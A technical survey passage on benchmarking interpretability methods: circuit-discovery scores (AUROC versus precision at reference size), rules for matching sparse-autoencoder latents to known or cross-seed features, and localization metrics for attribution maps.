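Tan and colleagues score the same methods both ways. They introduce Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a graph neural network on models with known circuits to predict which edges belong to the circuits of new models. They also adapt PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. For each model, their version trains a small network to select edges that preserve the model's output, without requiring a known circuit.

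Tan and colleagues designed GCL to take account of interactions between edges, which methods that score each edge separately can miss. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the task measure from patching two edges separately, and δ₁₂ is the change from patching both, the interaction is

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

When either edge alone is enough for the behaviour, δ₁ and δ₂ are both zero, but δ₁₂ is not. In GCL, related edges can exchange information through message passing before the network scores them.

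They trained GCL on 25 cases, each a model and its task, and tested all the methods on 16 others, 15 from InterpBench and one new. To keep near-copies of the training circuits out of the test, they grouped related cases. After merging query, key and value inputs, they discarded 48 InterpBench cases because their circuits were identical to those of 8 cases they kept. A simple average over the whole benchmark would therefore count a few circuits many times.

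The table gives medians over the 16 test cases. For the last two columns, each method could select no more edges than the reference contained.

| Method | AUROC, ten levels | AUROC, all score thresholds | Precision, capped size | Recall, capped size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | highest | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| PGExplainer | 0.950 | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| GCL | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
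| ACDC | below 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | below 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |

With ten levels, EAP-IG has the best median AUROC, followed by PGExplainer and GCL. With all score thresholds, ACDC rises from below these three to first, and PGExplainer falls from second to last of the five methods. At the capped size, ACDC has the best precision and EAP has the best recall, narrowly ahead of EAP-IG. All three comparisons use the same reference circuits and count a connection as a match only if it is exactly the right one.

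ACDC ranks first in the all-threshold comparison, but its lead of 0.004 over EAP-IG is too small to mean much because its curve is drawn from so few points. The curve has at most 16 points from different values of τ, plus the two end points, while EAP and the other methods that score edges have a point for every distinct score. Straight lines between widely spaced points can understate the area under ACDC's curve or hide a dip in its performance. Tan and colleagues treat the ten-level result as their main one because it evaluates every method at the same sizes.

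PGExplainer's fall is harder to explain because the two evaluations differ in more than the number of points. For the ten-level test, Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose between top-k and greedy selection, and between raw and absolute scores. For the other test, they applied a threshold to each method's edge scores. PGExplainer may have done worse without the choice of selection rule, or it may have ranked edges poorly at levels that the ten-level test skipped.

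The results for GCL also depend on how it was trained. Its ten-level median had a standard deviation of 0.014 across random seeds, more than three times the gap between GCL and PGExplainer. Cross-validation on the training cases selected one of 46 configurations. Another had a median of 0.962 on the test cases, so choosing the configuration by its test results would have put GCL ahead of PGExplainer. The choice of unit mattered here too, as the median for the selected design fell from 0.946 to 0.893 when GCL learned to score query, key and value inputs separately instead of pooling them into one connection.

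The summary number can understate how much one part of a method contributes. When Tan and colleagues removed message passing from GCL, the ten-level median fell only from 0.946 to 0.926. At the capped size, the scores fell much more, with precision dropping from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300.

### High AUROC, half the edges wrong

GCL's median AUROC was 0.946 out of a possible 1, but when it could select no more edges than the reference contained, its median precision was 0.534, so nearly half of the selected edges were wrong in a typical case. The two figures are compatible because reference circuits are small. After head promotion, the median reference in Tan and colleagues' test contained 5.7% of the model's edges.

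Their median test model has 262 edges, and their median reference circuit has 18, both counted before promotion. These medians need not come from the same model, but together they make a realistic example. The 244 edges outside the reference outnumber those in it by more than 13 to 1. Suppose that a method's top 18 edges include 10 from the reference and 8 others:

precision = 10/18 = 0.56

recall = 10/18 = 0.56

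false-positive rate = 8/244 = 0.033

Eight mistakes are almost half of the circuit but only 3.3% of the edges that the method could have wrongly included. Suppose also that the right and wrong edges are evenly mixed within the top 18, and that the other 8 reference edges are spread evenly over the next 42 places. Each of the first 10 reference edges then outranks 240 of the 244 wrong edges on average, and each of the other 8 outranks 219. The AUROC is

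(10 × 240 + 8 × 219) / (18 × 244) = 4152/4392 = 0.945

This is almost exactly GCL's median. If the model had 18 edges outside the reference instead of 244, the same recall and false-positive rate would give an average of 0.6 wrong edges alongside the 10 right ones, for a precision of about 0.94.

Most of the area under the curve also comes from circuits with too many wrong edges to be useful. In the 262-edge example, the reference circuit has 18 edges, and a found circuit with 18 wrong edges has a false-positive rate of 18/244 = 7.4%. Circuits on the remaining 93% of the horizontal axis have more wrong edges than the reference has edges.

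When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the IOI task, runs that kept more than 10% of the model's edges sometimes took several hours. They did not expect such large circuits to be very important for circuit discovery, but most of the points on their best curves came from these circuits. In GPT-2 small, 10% is about 3,300 edges, more than three times as many as in their reference circuit for IOI.

Getting half the edges right is still far better than chance, since selecting 18 of the 262 edges at random would give a precision of 18/262 = 0.07 on average. GCL's ranking would therefore be a good way to narrow a search for the circuit, but a poor basis for claiming to have identified its individual connections.

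Precision and recall at the reference's size are easy to report alongside an AUROC, since the size of a known circuit is also known. Another option is average precision, which averages precision over the ranking as recall rises. The many edges that a method correctly leaves out do not raise this score. Tan and colleagues report mean average precision of 0.615 for EAP-IG, 0.581 for ACDC, 0.553 for PGExplainer, 0.489 for GCL and 0.487 for EAP.

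### Why ACDC and EAP have each come out ahead

Papers have disagreed about whether ACDC or EAP is better at recovering circuits. Part of this disagreement was already visible in Conmy and colleagues' 2023 paper, which predates EAP. Their version of HISP is attribution patching on nodes, apart from taking absolute values, so it is closely related to EAP. On IOI, ACDC had the higher edge AUROC when both methods used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (0.869 to 0.789), but HISP did when both used the logit difference (0.836 to 0.589). The same reversal occurred on the year-completion task.

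Components that work against the right answer partly explain ACDC's drop. Removing a negative name mover increases the logit difference, so ACDC discards these heads when it is set to keep the logit difference high. Conmy and colleagues' IOI runs never recovered the negative heads with this measure. KL divergence penalises any large change to the model's predictions, including an improvement, so using it favours keeping these heads. Even then, ACDC found them only at very low τ, when it also included heads outside the reference. EAP avoids this problem because it ranks edges by absolute score.

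Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues, including Conmy, reported that EAP outperformed ACDC on two of three hand-found circuits. ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence. EAP cannot use KL divergence in this setting because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. The paper's title says that attribution patching outperforms automated circuit discovery, but three tasks with imperfect references are weak evidence for a general ranking. Syed and colleagues list errors in human-found circuits as a source of noise.

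InterpBench reported the opposite result in 2024. Gupta and colleagues compared the methods' AUROCs using the Vargha–Delaney effect size, which is the probability that a randomly chosen result from one method is higher than one from the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. ACDC scored 0.91 against EAP, a large advantage, but only 0.555 against EAP-IG, just below their threshold for a small effect. EAP scored 0.111 against EAP-IG.

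EAP most likely performs poorly because the single gradient it uses is misleading in these models. EAP-IG, which averages several gradients, removes nearly all of ACDC's advantage. This explanation also fits with the very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues observed in these models. It does not suggest that estimating effects from gradients is a bad approach in general.

Direct experiments do not guarantee a better ranking either. On Mueller and colleagues' model with a known IOI circuit, patching every edge individually had an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.44 for random scores. They suggest that the exact method may have done worse because its long running time led them to use fewer examples. They also point out that it tests each edge separately and can miss the effect of removing several together. ACDC is less prone to this second problem because each of its tests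 takes earlier removals into account.

The value that replaces an edge's activation can matter more than the choice of method. When Conmy and colleagues used activations from corrupted inputs, ACDC had edge AUROCs of 0.679 and 0.200 on two compiled programs. When they used zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly. On IOI, the same change lowered the score of ACDC with KL divergence from 0.869 to 0.539.

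Tan and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that ACDC and EAP perform similarly on a typical InterpBench-style model. Across all score thresholds, ACDC's median AUROC is 0.979 and EAP's is 0.960. Their means differ by about three times as much (0.956 and 0.896), which suggests that EAP does very badly on a few models. EAP-IG's mean is 0.949, so averaging the gradients seems to prevent most of those failures.

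Syed and colleagues also combined the two methods, using EAP to discard unlikely edges in the docstring model and then running ACDC on the rest. This recovered the reference circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend using the methods in that order.

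## Matching learned features to known features

Heads and edges are identified by their position in the model, so if a method marks the edge from head 9.6 to the output, a researcher can look up whether that edge belongs to the reference circuit. Researchers can't look up the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns in this way, so they must judge from a feature's direction or behaviour whether it is the same as a known one. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can give very different recovery rates for the same SAE.

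### Why SAE features have no fixed names

An SAE's learned directions are its latents. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, it rewrites an activation vector a by computing

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which produces one number per latent. A latent fires when its number is above zero, and the non-linear function σ keeps most of the numbers at zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction â adds up the directions of the latents that fire, each multiplied by its number in f. The b terms are learned offsets. Training reduces the squared difference between a and â while keeping few latents active, through either a penalty or a fixed limit.

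SAEs usually have many more latents than the activation has dimensions because, under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features slightly overlapping directions.

The numbering of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, shuffling the latents doesn't change what the SAE computes, as long as each latent's encoder and decoder weights move together. Latent 5 in one SAE therefore has no special relation to latent 5 in another, or to the fifth feature on a researcher's list.

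To get a list of known features, researchers can build a synthetic dictionary. They choose a set of feature directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, and train an SAE on the results. They can then compare the SAE's latents with the directions they chose.

### Rules for deciding on a match

Most rules start from the cosine of the angle between two directions. If vᵢ is a known feature and dⱼ is a latent's decoder direction, both scaled to length 1, their cosine is

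Sᵢⱼ = vᵢ · dⱼ

It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest-neighbour rule matches each known feature to the latent with the highest cosine:

recovery(i) = maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. The rule is quick to compute, but it can match several features to the same latent.

One-to-one matching prevents that. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing π with the highest total cosine that uses each latent at most once. The average over the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define for L latents and N known features as

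MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |Sᵢ,π(i)|

Because of the absolute value, a latent that points exactly the wrong way gets full marks. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign.

Both rules give a cosine for each matched feature. To turn these cosines into a recovery rate, a researcher sets a matching threshold θ, here a cosine cut-off, and calculates the share of features whose matched cosine is at least θ.

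Two latents can point the same way and still fire on different inputs. A rule can instead compare firing patterns. If A is the set of inputs on which a known feature is present and F is the set on which the latent fires, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compute

precision = |A ∩ F| / |F|

recall = |A ∩ F| / |A|

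F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here count inputs for a single latent, whereas earlier they counted marks and sites.

The remaining two rules compare one SAE with another. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablates a latent, then separately ablates its match in the other SAE, and compares the effects on the model's output. If δᵢ is the first change and δ_π(i) the second, the error is

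ε = Σ ‖δ_π(i) − δᵢ‖² / Σ ‖δᵢ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

### One matrix, three recovery rates

Suppose that an SAE with three latents has the following cosines with three planted features.

| Feature | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
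| B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, A and B both match latent 1 and C matches latent 2. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.7 gives a recovery rate of 3/3. The one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine, 2.18, matches A with 1, B with 3 and C with 2. This lowers B's cosine to 0.40, so the recovery rate at the same cut-off falls to 2/3. If the cut-off for this pairing is raised to 0.95, only A passes and the rate is 1/3. The mean best cosine under the nearest-neighbour rule is 0.84, while the MCC under one-to-one matching is 0.73.

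The pairing with the highest total cosine doesn't always have the most matches. Suppose a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, feature A has cosines of 0.99 and 0.70 with latents 1 and 2, and feature B has cosines of 0.70 and 0.42 with them. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with 1 and B with 2, because their total cosine is 1.41 and the other pairing's is 1.40. This produces one match instead of two.

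Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the cut-off determines how similar two features must be to share a latent. If one latent has a cosine of at least θ with two features, the cosine between those features must be at least 2θ² − 1. At θ = 0.95 this minimum is 0.81, so only near-duplicates can share a latent. At θ = 0.7 it is −0.02, so even perpendicular features can. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the rule counts both as recovered although the SAE has merged them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes a stricter check that rules this out by counting a match above 0.7 only if neither direction has another partner above 0.7.

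### The best match expected by chance

Even an SAE that has learned nothing will have some latent fairly close to each known feature. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the probability that it exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2) or less. Among N random directions, the expected number above t is then about N exp(−dt²/2). The best cosine should be near the point where this number falls to 1:

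N exp(−dt²/2) = 1

t = √(2 ln N / d)

For N = 3,200 and d = 100, the formula gives √(2 × 8.07 / 100) = 0.40. This is slightly too high because the exponential overstates how common large cosines are. A more exact calculation gives about 0.35.

The dimension matters far more than the number of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.16 and their exact calculation 0.15. Their shortcut, √(ln N / d), omits the factor of 2 and gives 0.11. A best cosine of 0.4 would be unremarkable in 100 dimensions but more than ten standard deviations above zero in 768.

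Rules based on firing have a similar floor. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues show in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) that for m random latents and n samples, the expected MCC based on correlations between activations grows like √(2 ln m / n). With 3,200 latents, that is 0.40 for 100 samples and 0.13 for 1,000. More data lowers this floor, whereas the floor for cosines depends on the dimension of the model's activations, which the researcher can't change. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) chooses the best-correlated latent on one data set and measures its correlation on a second, so that a lucky match in the first doesn't raise the score. As a reference for cosine scores, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports the average match between two random dictionaries of the same size.

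"MCC" also has at least three meanings in these papers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average cosines over one-to-one pairs, Joshi and colleagues average correlations over one-to-one pairs, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* averages correlations without requiring one-to-one pairs. MCCs from different papers are comparable only if they are defined the same way.

Correlation between the known factors can inflate a score, as chance can. Joshi and colleagues constructed representations from known factors by hand, so that poor training could not explain any errors. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC reached 0.97 for a representation that mixed them. A latent that tracks a blend of two factors will correlate with both if the factors nearly always rise and fall together.

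### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, where the chance cosine is about 0.35 to 0.40. In their first setting, each feature was present in 0.625% of samples, so about 20 were active at once. They favored the SAEs by matching both numbers, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once.

Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE. Three of them explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a learned latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which applies the limit to each sample separately, recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that this stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.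 TopK's result shows that the features were recoverable, but one could not tell from the 67% reconstruction score that the other three types had missed them.

In the second setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

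These rates give every feature equal weight, however rare it is. Korznikov and colleagues spread the firing probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, so the most frequent share q of the features accounts for about 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all firings. If the SAEs found exactly the most frequent features, weighting by firings would raise the rate from 0.08 to 0.55 for the weaker types and from 0.43 to 0.99 for TopK. Equal weights make more sense when looking for a rare but dangerous feature, while weighting by firings is arguably fairer when summarising what usually happens in a model.

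### Typical cosines of 0.5 to 0.7

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an experiment that a published research agenda had specified in advance, including the matching rule. Under this rule, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers the dictionary only if every feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The synthetic dictionary has 256 features in 64 dimensions. In some conditions, certain features appear only when a "parent" feature is also present, and theory predicts that the SAE will merge the two.

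None of the 200 SAEs did so, and none merged a pair of features. Their reconstruction was nearly perfect, but they activated about 12 to 28 times as many latents as there were true features present. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. The table gives averages for the conditions in which half of the possible pairs were nested. The middle column of cosines uses nearest neighbours, and the last uses one-to-one matching.

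| Sparsity penalty | Latents | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or more | Features matched at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Recovery depends heavily on the cut-off. In the third row, it is 0.5% at 0.95 and 9% at 0.90. Since the median best cosine is 0.73, more than half of the features would count as recovered with a nearest-neighbour cut-off of 0.7. The same SAEs would seem to fail under the planned rule and partly succeed under a rule that many papers use. A median of 0.47 is also weaker evidence of recovery than it may seem, because 256 random latents in 64 dimensions would give a median of about 0.34.

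Doubling the training length for the condition in the third row barely helped, moving the median from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with a faster and more common procedure, covering all 165 planned conditions, and again found no full recovery. However, a third of those SAEs had only 128 latents, so full recovery was impossible for them. The highest average share of matched features in any condition was 4.6%. All of these SAEs use the original design with a simple sparsity penalty, so the result may not hold for TopK SAEs, which did much better in Korznikov and colleagues' first setting.

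### The right direction at the wrong time

SynthSAEBench is larger and more realistic. Its 16,384 features vary in frequency, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature fires only when a more general one does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, at several levels of sparsity.

Matryoshka SAEs, which train each of several nested subsets of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own, had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. The top SAE in a ranking by reconstruction would therefore have been one of the worst at matching features.

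The best average F1 was about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression classifiers with the correct labels, and these reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was present in the activations. The shortfall can't be due to features having a more complicated form, because every feature in this benchmark is a single direction.

MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more from sample to sample, MCC improved and F1 fell for every SAE. They explain that strong variation makes a feature's direction stand out, but makes the feature hard to distinguish from interference by other features when it is weakest. A claim that an SAE has found a feature could therefore be right about the feature's direction but wrong about when it is present.

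Neither score measures how many of the known features the SAE misses. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, MCC averages over only 4,096 pairs. An SAE whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most frequent features would score 1 on both MCC and F1 while missing three quarters of the features, so both scores are closer to precision than to recall. F1 also allows two latents to match the same feature. The benchmark tracks such duplicates with a uniqueness score, which is the number of different features among the latents' best matches divided by the number of latents.

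### When there is no list of features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect benchmarks. Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check some of these benchmarks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types and compared their MCC and F1 with their scores on synthetic versions of tests from SAEBench, the standard suite.

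Two tests did badly. Both ablate the latents most closely associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. Scores from the first, spurious correlation removal, were negatively correlated with true quality when the test ablated many latents. The second, targeted probe perturbation, gave SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B lower scores the longer they trained. It was also very noisy. Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, ablating 50 latents, and got a mean score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single runs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the mean score, to show a reliable difference. The most dependable test, which trains classifiers on a few latents for 113 data sets, had a mean score of 0.800 and needed a difference of only 0.008.

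Korznikov and colleagues found that some indirect scores barely depend on learning the right directions. They trained SAEs while keeping the encoder or decoder at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so a cut-off of 0.7 would count every latent as a match for the random direction it started from.

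Makelov and colleagues avoid matching directions. For the IOI task, they average a component's activations over all prompts with a particular indirect object, such as "Mary", and subtract the overall average:

u(IO = Mary) = E[a | IO = Mary] − E[a]

Makelov and colleagues then test whether SAE latents allow as much control over the model as these supervised directions. Some SAEs trained on the task allowed about as much. Under this approach, an SAE can score well even if it represents the same information in a different but equally useful way. However, researchers must know the relevant attributes in advance, and Makelov and colleagues took theirs from the IOI circuit, which had been found by hand.

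### Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds

Another option is to train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights, or seeds, and use one as the reference for the other. If a feature appears with one seed but not the other, the claim that it belongs to the model is harder to defend. Agreement doesn't prove that the shared features are real, since both SAEs may have the same errors.

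Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M. Only 42% of latents were shared under their matching rule, and only 30% were shared for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise.

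In practice, requiring one-to-one matches seems to make little difference when comparing seeds. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same shared fraction with nearest-neighbour matching. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the two rules gave almost the same set of matched features (intersection over union 0.978). For most latents, the nearest neighbour is evidently also the one-to-one partner, unlike for feature B in the three-by-three example.

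Cosine thresholds can exclude many more latents than the requirement that the encoder and decoder matchings agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% of all latents met this condition and had both cosines above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%.

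Part of that high agreement may come from shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent, so the SAEs probably shared them. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found this problem in studies of archetypal SAEs, a variant with a reputation for stability. The runs in those studies shared their entire decoder initialization, so they agreed perfectly before training, and much of their final agreement was left over from initialization.

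A cosine cut-off of 0.7 remains common. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean best cosine, the fraction of latents with a best cosine above 0.7, and the fraction shared under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels a feature stable if its best cosine is at least 0.7 with every other seed and unstable if it reaches 0.7 with none. It trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups and leaves out the features in between, which presumably makes the task easier.

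A cut-off of 0.7 was sensible for Paulo and Belrose's SAEs because the cosines formed a high group and a low group, so moving the cut-off slightly would reclassify few features. It would be a poor choice for SAEs like Plascencia's, where the typical best cosine can be almost exactly 0.7. Plotting the cosines or repeating the count at several cut-offs would show which situation applies.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means for an ablation

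Li's study gives the clearest evidence of how close two latents must be for a practical purpose. It uses the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched them one-to-one with latents in each of the other four by decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

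| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed the ablation test had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7. But 41% of the pairs above 0.7 failed the test in the first setting, 21% in the second and 11% in the third. The cut-off is useful for discarding pairs that would fail, but exceeding it doesn't show that two latents do the same thing.

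The test seems sound. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. In another check, Li kept every decoder direction in place but moved the encoder weights to different latents. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

Li also used a separate set of 2,560 pairs to find the cut-offs that best predicted the outcome, which were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. The usual cut-off of 0.7 was almost exactly right for the encoder but far too low for the decoder. In the first setting of the table, the fitted cut-offs wrongly accepted 4 pairs, compared with 208 when both cut-offs were 0.7, but they also rejected 53 of the 304 pairs that passed.

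A little algebra shows why the decoder cut-off must be so high. Li writes the error at the layer where the ablation takes place as

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' firing strengths across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall firing strengths. If the latents fire identically (ρ = r = 1) and c = 0.7, the error is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. The most favourable value of r is cρ, which reduces the error to 1 − c²ρ². To get this down to 0.25, cρ must be at least √0.75 = 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore can't pass at that layer, however well its firing matches. With a decoder cosine of 0.96, ρ must still be at least 0.90.

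This layer error predicted the final outcome better than the two cosines did, with 23 to 34 mistakes per setting instead of 57 to 86. In the first setting, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 for the full test. It can't completely replace the full test, because one pair with a layer error of 0.18 repeatedly had an output error of about 0.45 after the later layers had run.

Firing patterns matter even more when the two SAEs belong to different layers, because a decoder direction may not mean the same thing in both. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the contexts in which it fires most strongly and measure the distance between two latents' sets of contexts in a shared space. They report more accurate matches than with decoder directions, both between neighbouring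 layers and across many layers.

Li's cosine cut-offs, 0.96 and 0.71, come from vision models and depend on the chosen limit on ε. When Li lowered that limit from 0.25 to 0.1, the share of pairs that passed fell from 12% to 7.5% in the first setting and from 70% to 61% in the third. There is no reason to expect the same cut-offs to be right for a language model, or for steering instead of ablation. But researchers can fit their own in the same way, by running the full test on a sample of pairs and choosing the cosines that best predict the result.

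## Matching attribution maps to regions of an input

Pixels and words have fixed positions, unlike SAE latents, so it is already known which part of a heat map corresponds to which part of a photograph. Matching is still difficult because the target has a size and a shape. Someone who outlines a duck marks thousands of pixels, while a method may highlight only its head, or the duck and half of the pond. The matching rule must therefore specify how much overlap is enough.

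### How a map scores pixels

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image, or each token of a text, a score for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. One simple method, Gradient × Input, computes

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f_c/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is one input value and f_c is the model's score for class c. Apart from the sign, this is the EAP formula with zero as the corrupted value. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a researcher must combine three scores into one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best result for each method and metric, so their scores are somewhat optimistic.

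Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by its average gradient, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, often 7 or 14 cells across, which software stretches to the size of the image. LIME and KernelSHAP instead divide the image into patches called superpixels, hide combinations of them and estimate how much each superpixel affects the output. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score.

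### Comparing a map with a marked region

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest score. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced it, counts a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the right category and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits / (hits + misses), averaged over categories. The paper also extended every marked region by 15 pixels, to be fairer to a method whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The images were 224 pixels on that side, so each cell covered 32 pixels and the margin was about half a cell.

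This margin is a matching threshold, like the acceptance radius in radiology, and it helps most with small objects. It expands a square 20 pixels wide to 50 pixels wide, multiplying its area by 6.25, but it increases the area of a square 100 pixels wide by only 69%.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The researcher first binarizes the map by keeping the set P of pixels that score at least τ. If G is the marked region,

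IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

The map counts as a match if its IoU is at least δ, usually 0.5. This rule needs both a score threshold, τ, and a matching threshold, δ.

Relevance-mass measures need neither. Arras and colleagues define

mass accuracy = (sum of R inside G) / (sum of R over the whole image)

Other papers call much the same quantity attribution localization or the energy-based pointing game. A large region gets a high share even from a uniform map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) correct for this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* by dividing the share by the fraction of the image that the region covers. They call the result enrichment, and it is 1 for a uniform map. Arras and colleagues also define rank accuracy, the share of the |G| highest-scoring pixels that lie inside G. This is the same idea as measuring a circuit's precision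 at the size of the reference.

Pixel average precision uses every score threshold. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, compute the precision and recall of the pixels that pass each threshold τₗ and add up

PxAP = Σ PxPrec(τₗ) × (PxRec(τₗ) − PxRec(τₗ₋₁))

They pool the pixels of all test images, so large objects count for more than small ones.

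All these measures also work for text, with tokens instead of pixels and a marked phrase instead of a region. A long phrase is easier to hit by chance than a short one.

### A hit for the peak and a miss for the area

Suppose that an image has 36 pixels, 12 of which show a duck, and that a method produces this map.

| Score | Pixels on the duck | Pixels elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0 |
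| 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 21 |

The highest-scoring pixel is on the duck, so the map is a hit under the pointing game. With τ = 0.5, six pixels remain and four of them are on the duck. The IoU is 4/(12 + 2) = 0.29, which is a miss at δ = 0.5. With τ = 0.3, twelve pixels remain and nine are on the duck, so the IoU rises to 9/(12 + 3) = 0.60 and the map becomes a hit.

The other measures fall in between. Mass accuracy is 5.7/9.4 = 0.61. The duck covers a third of the image, so enrichment is 1.8. Rank accuracy is 9/12 = 0.75, and average precision is 0.73.

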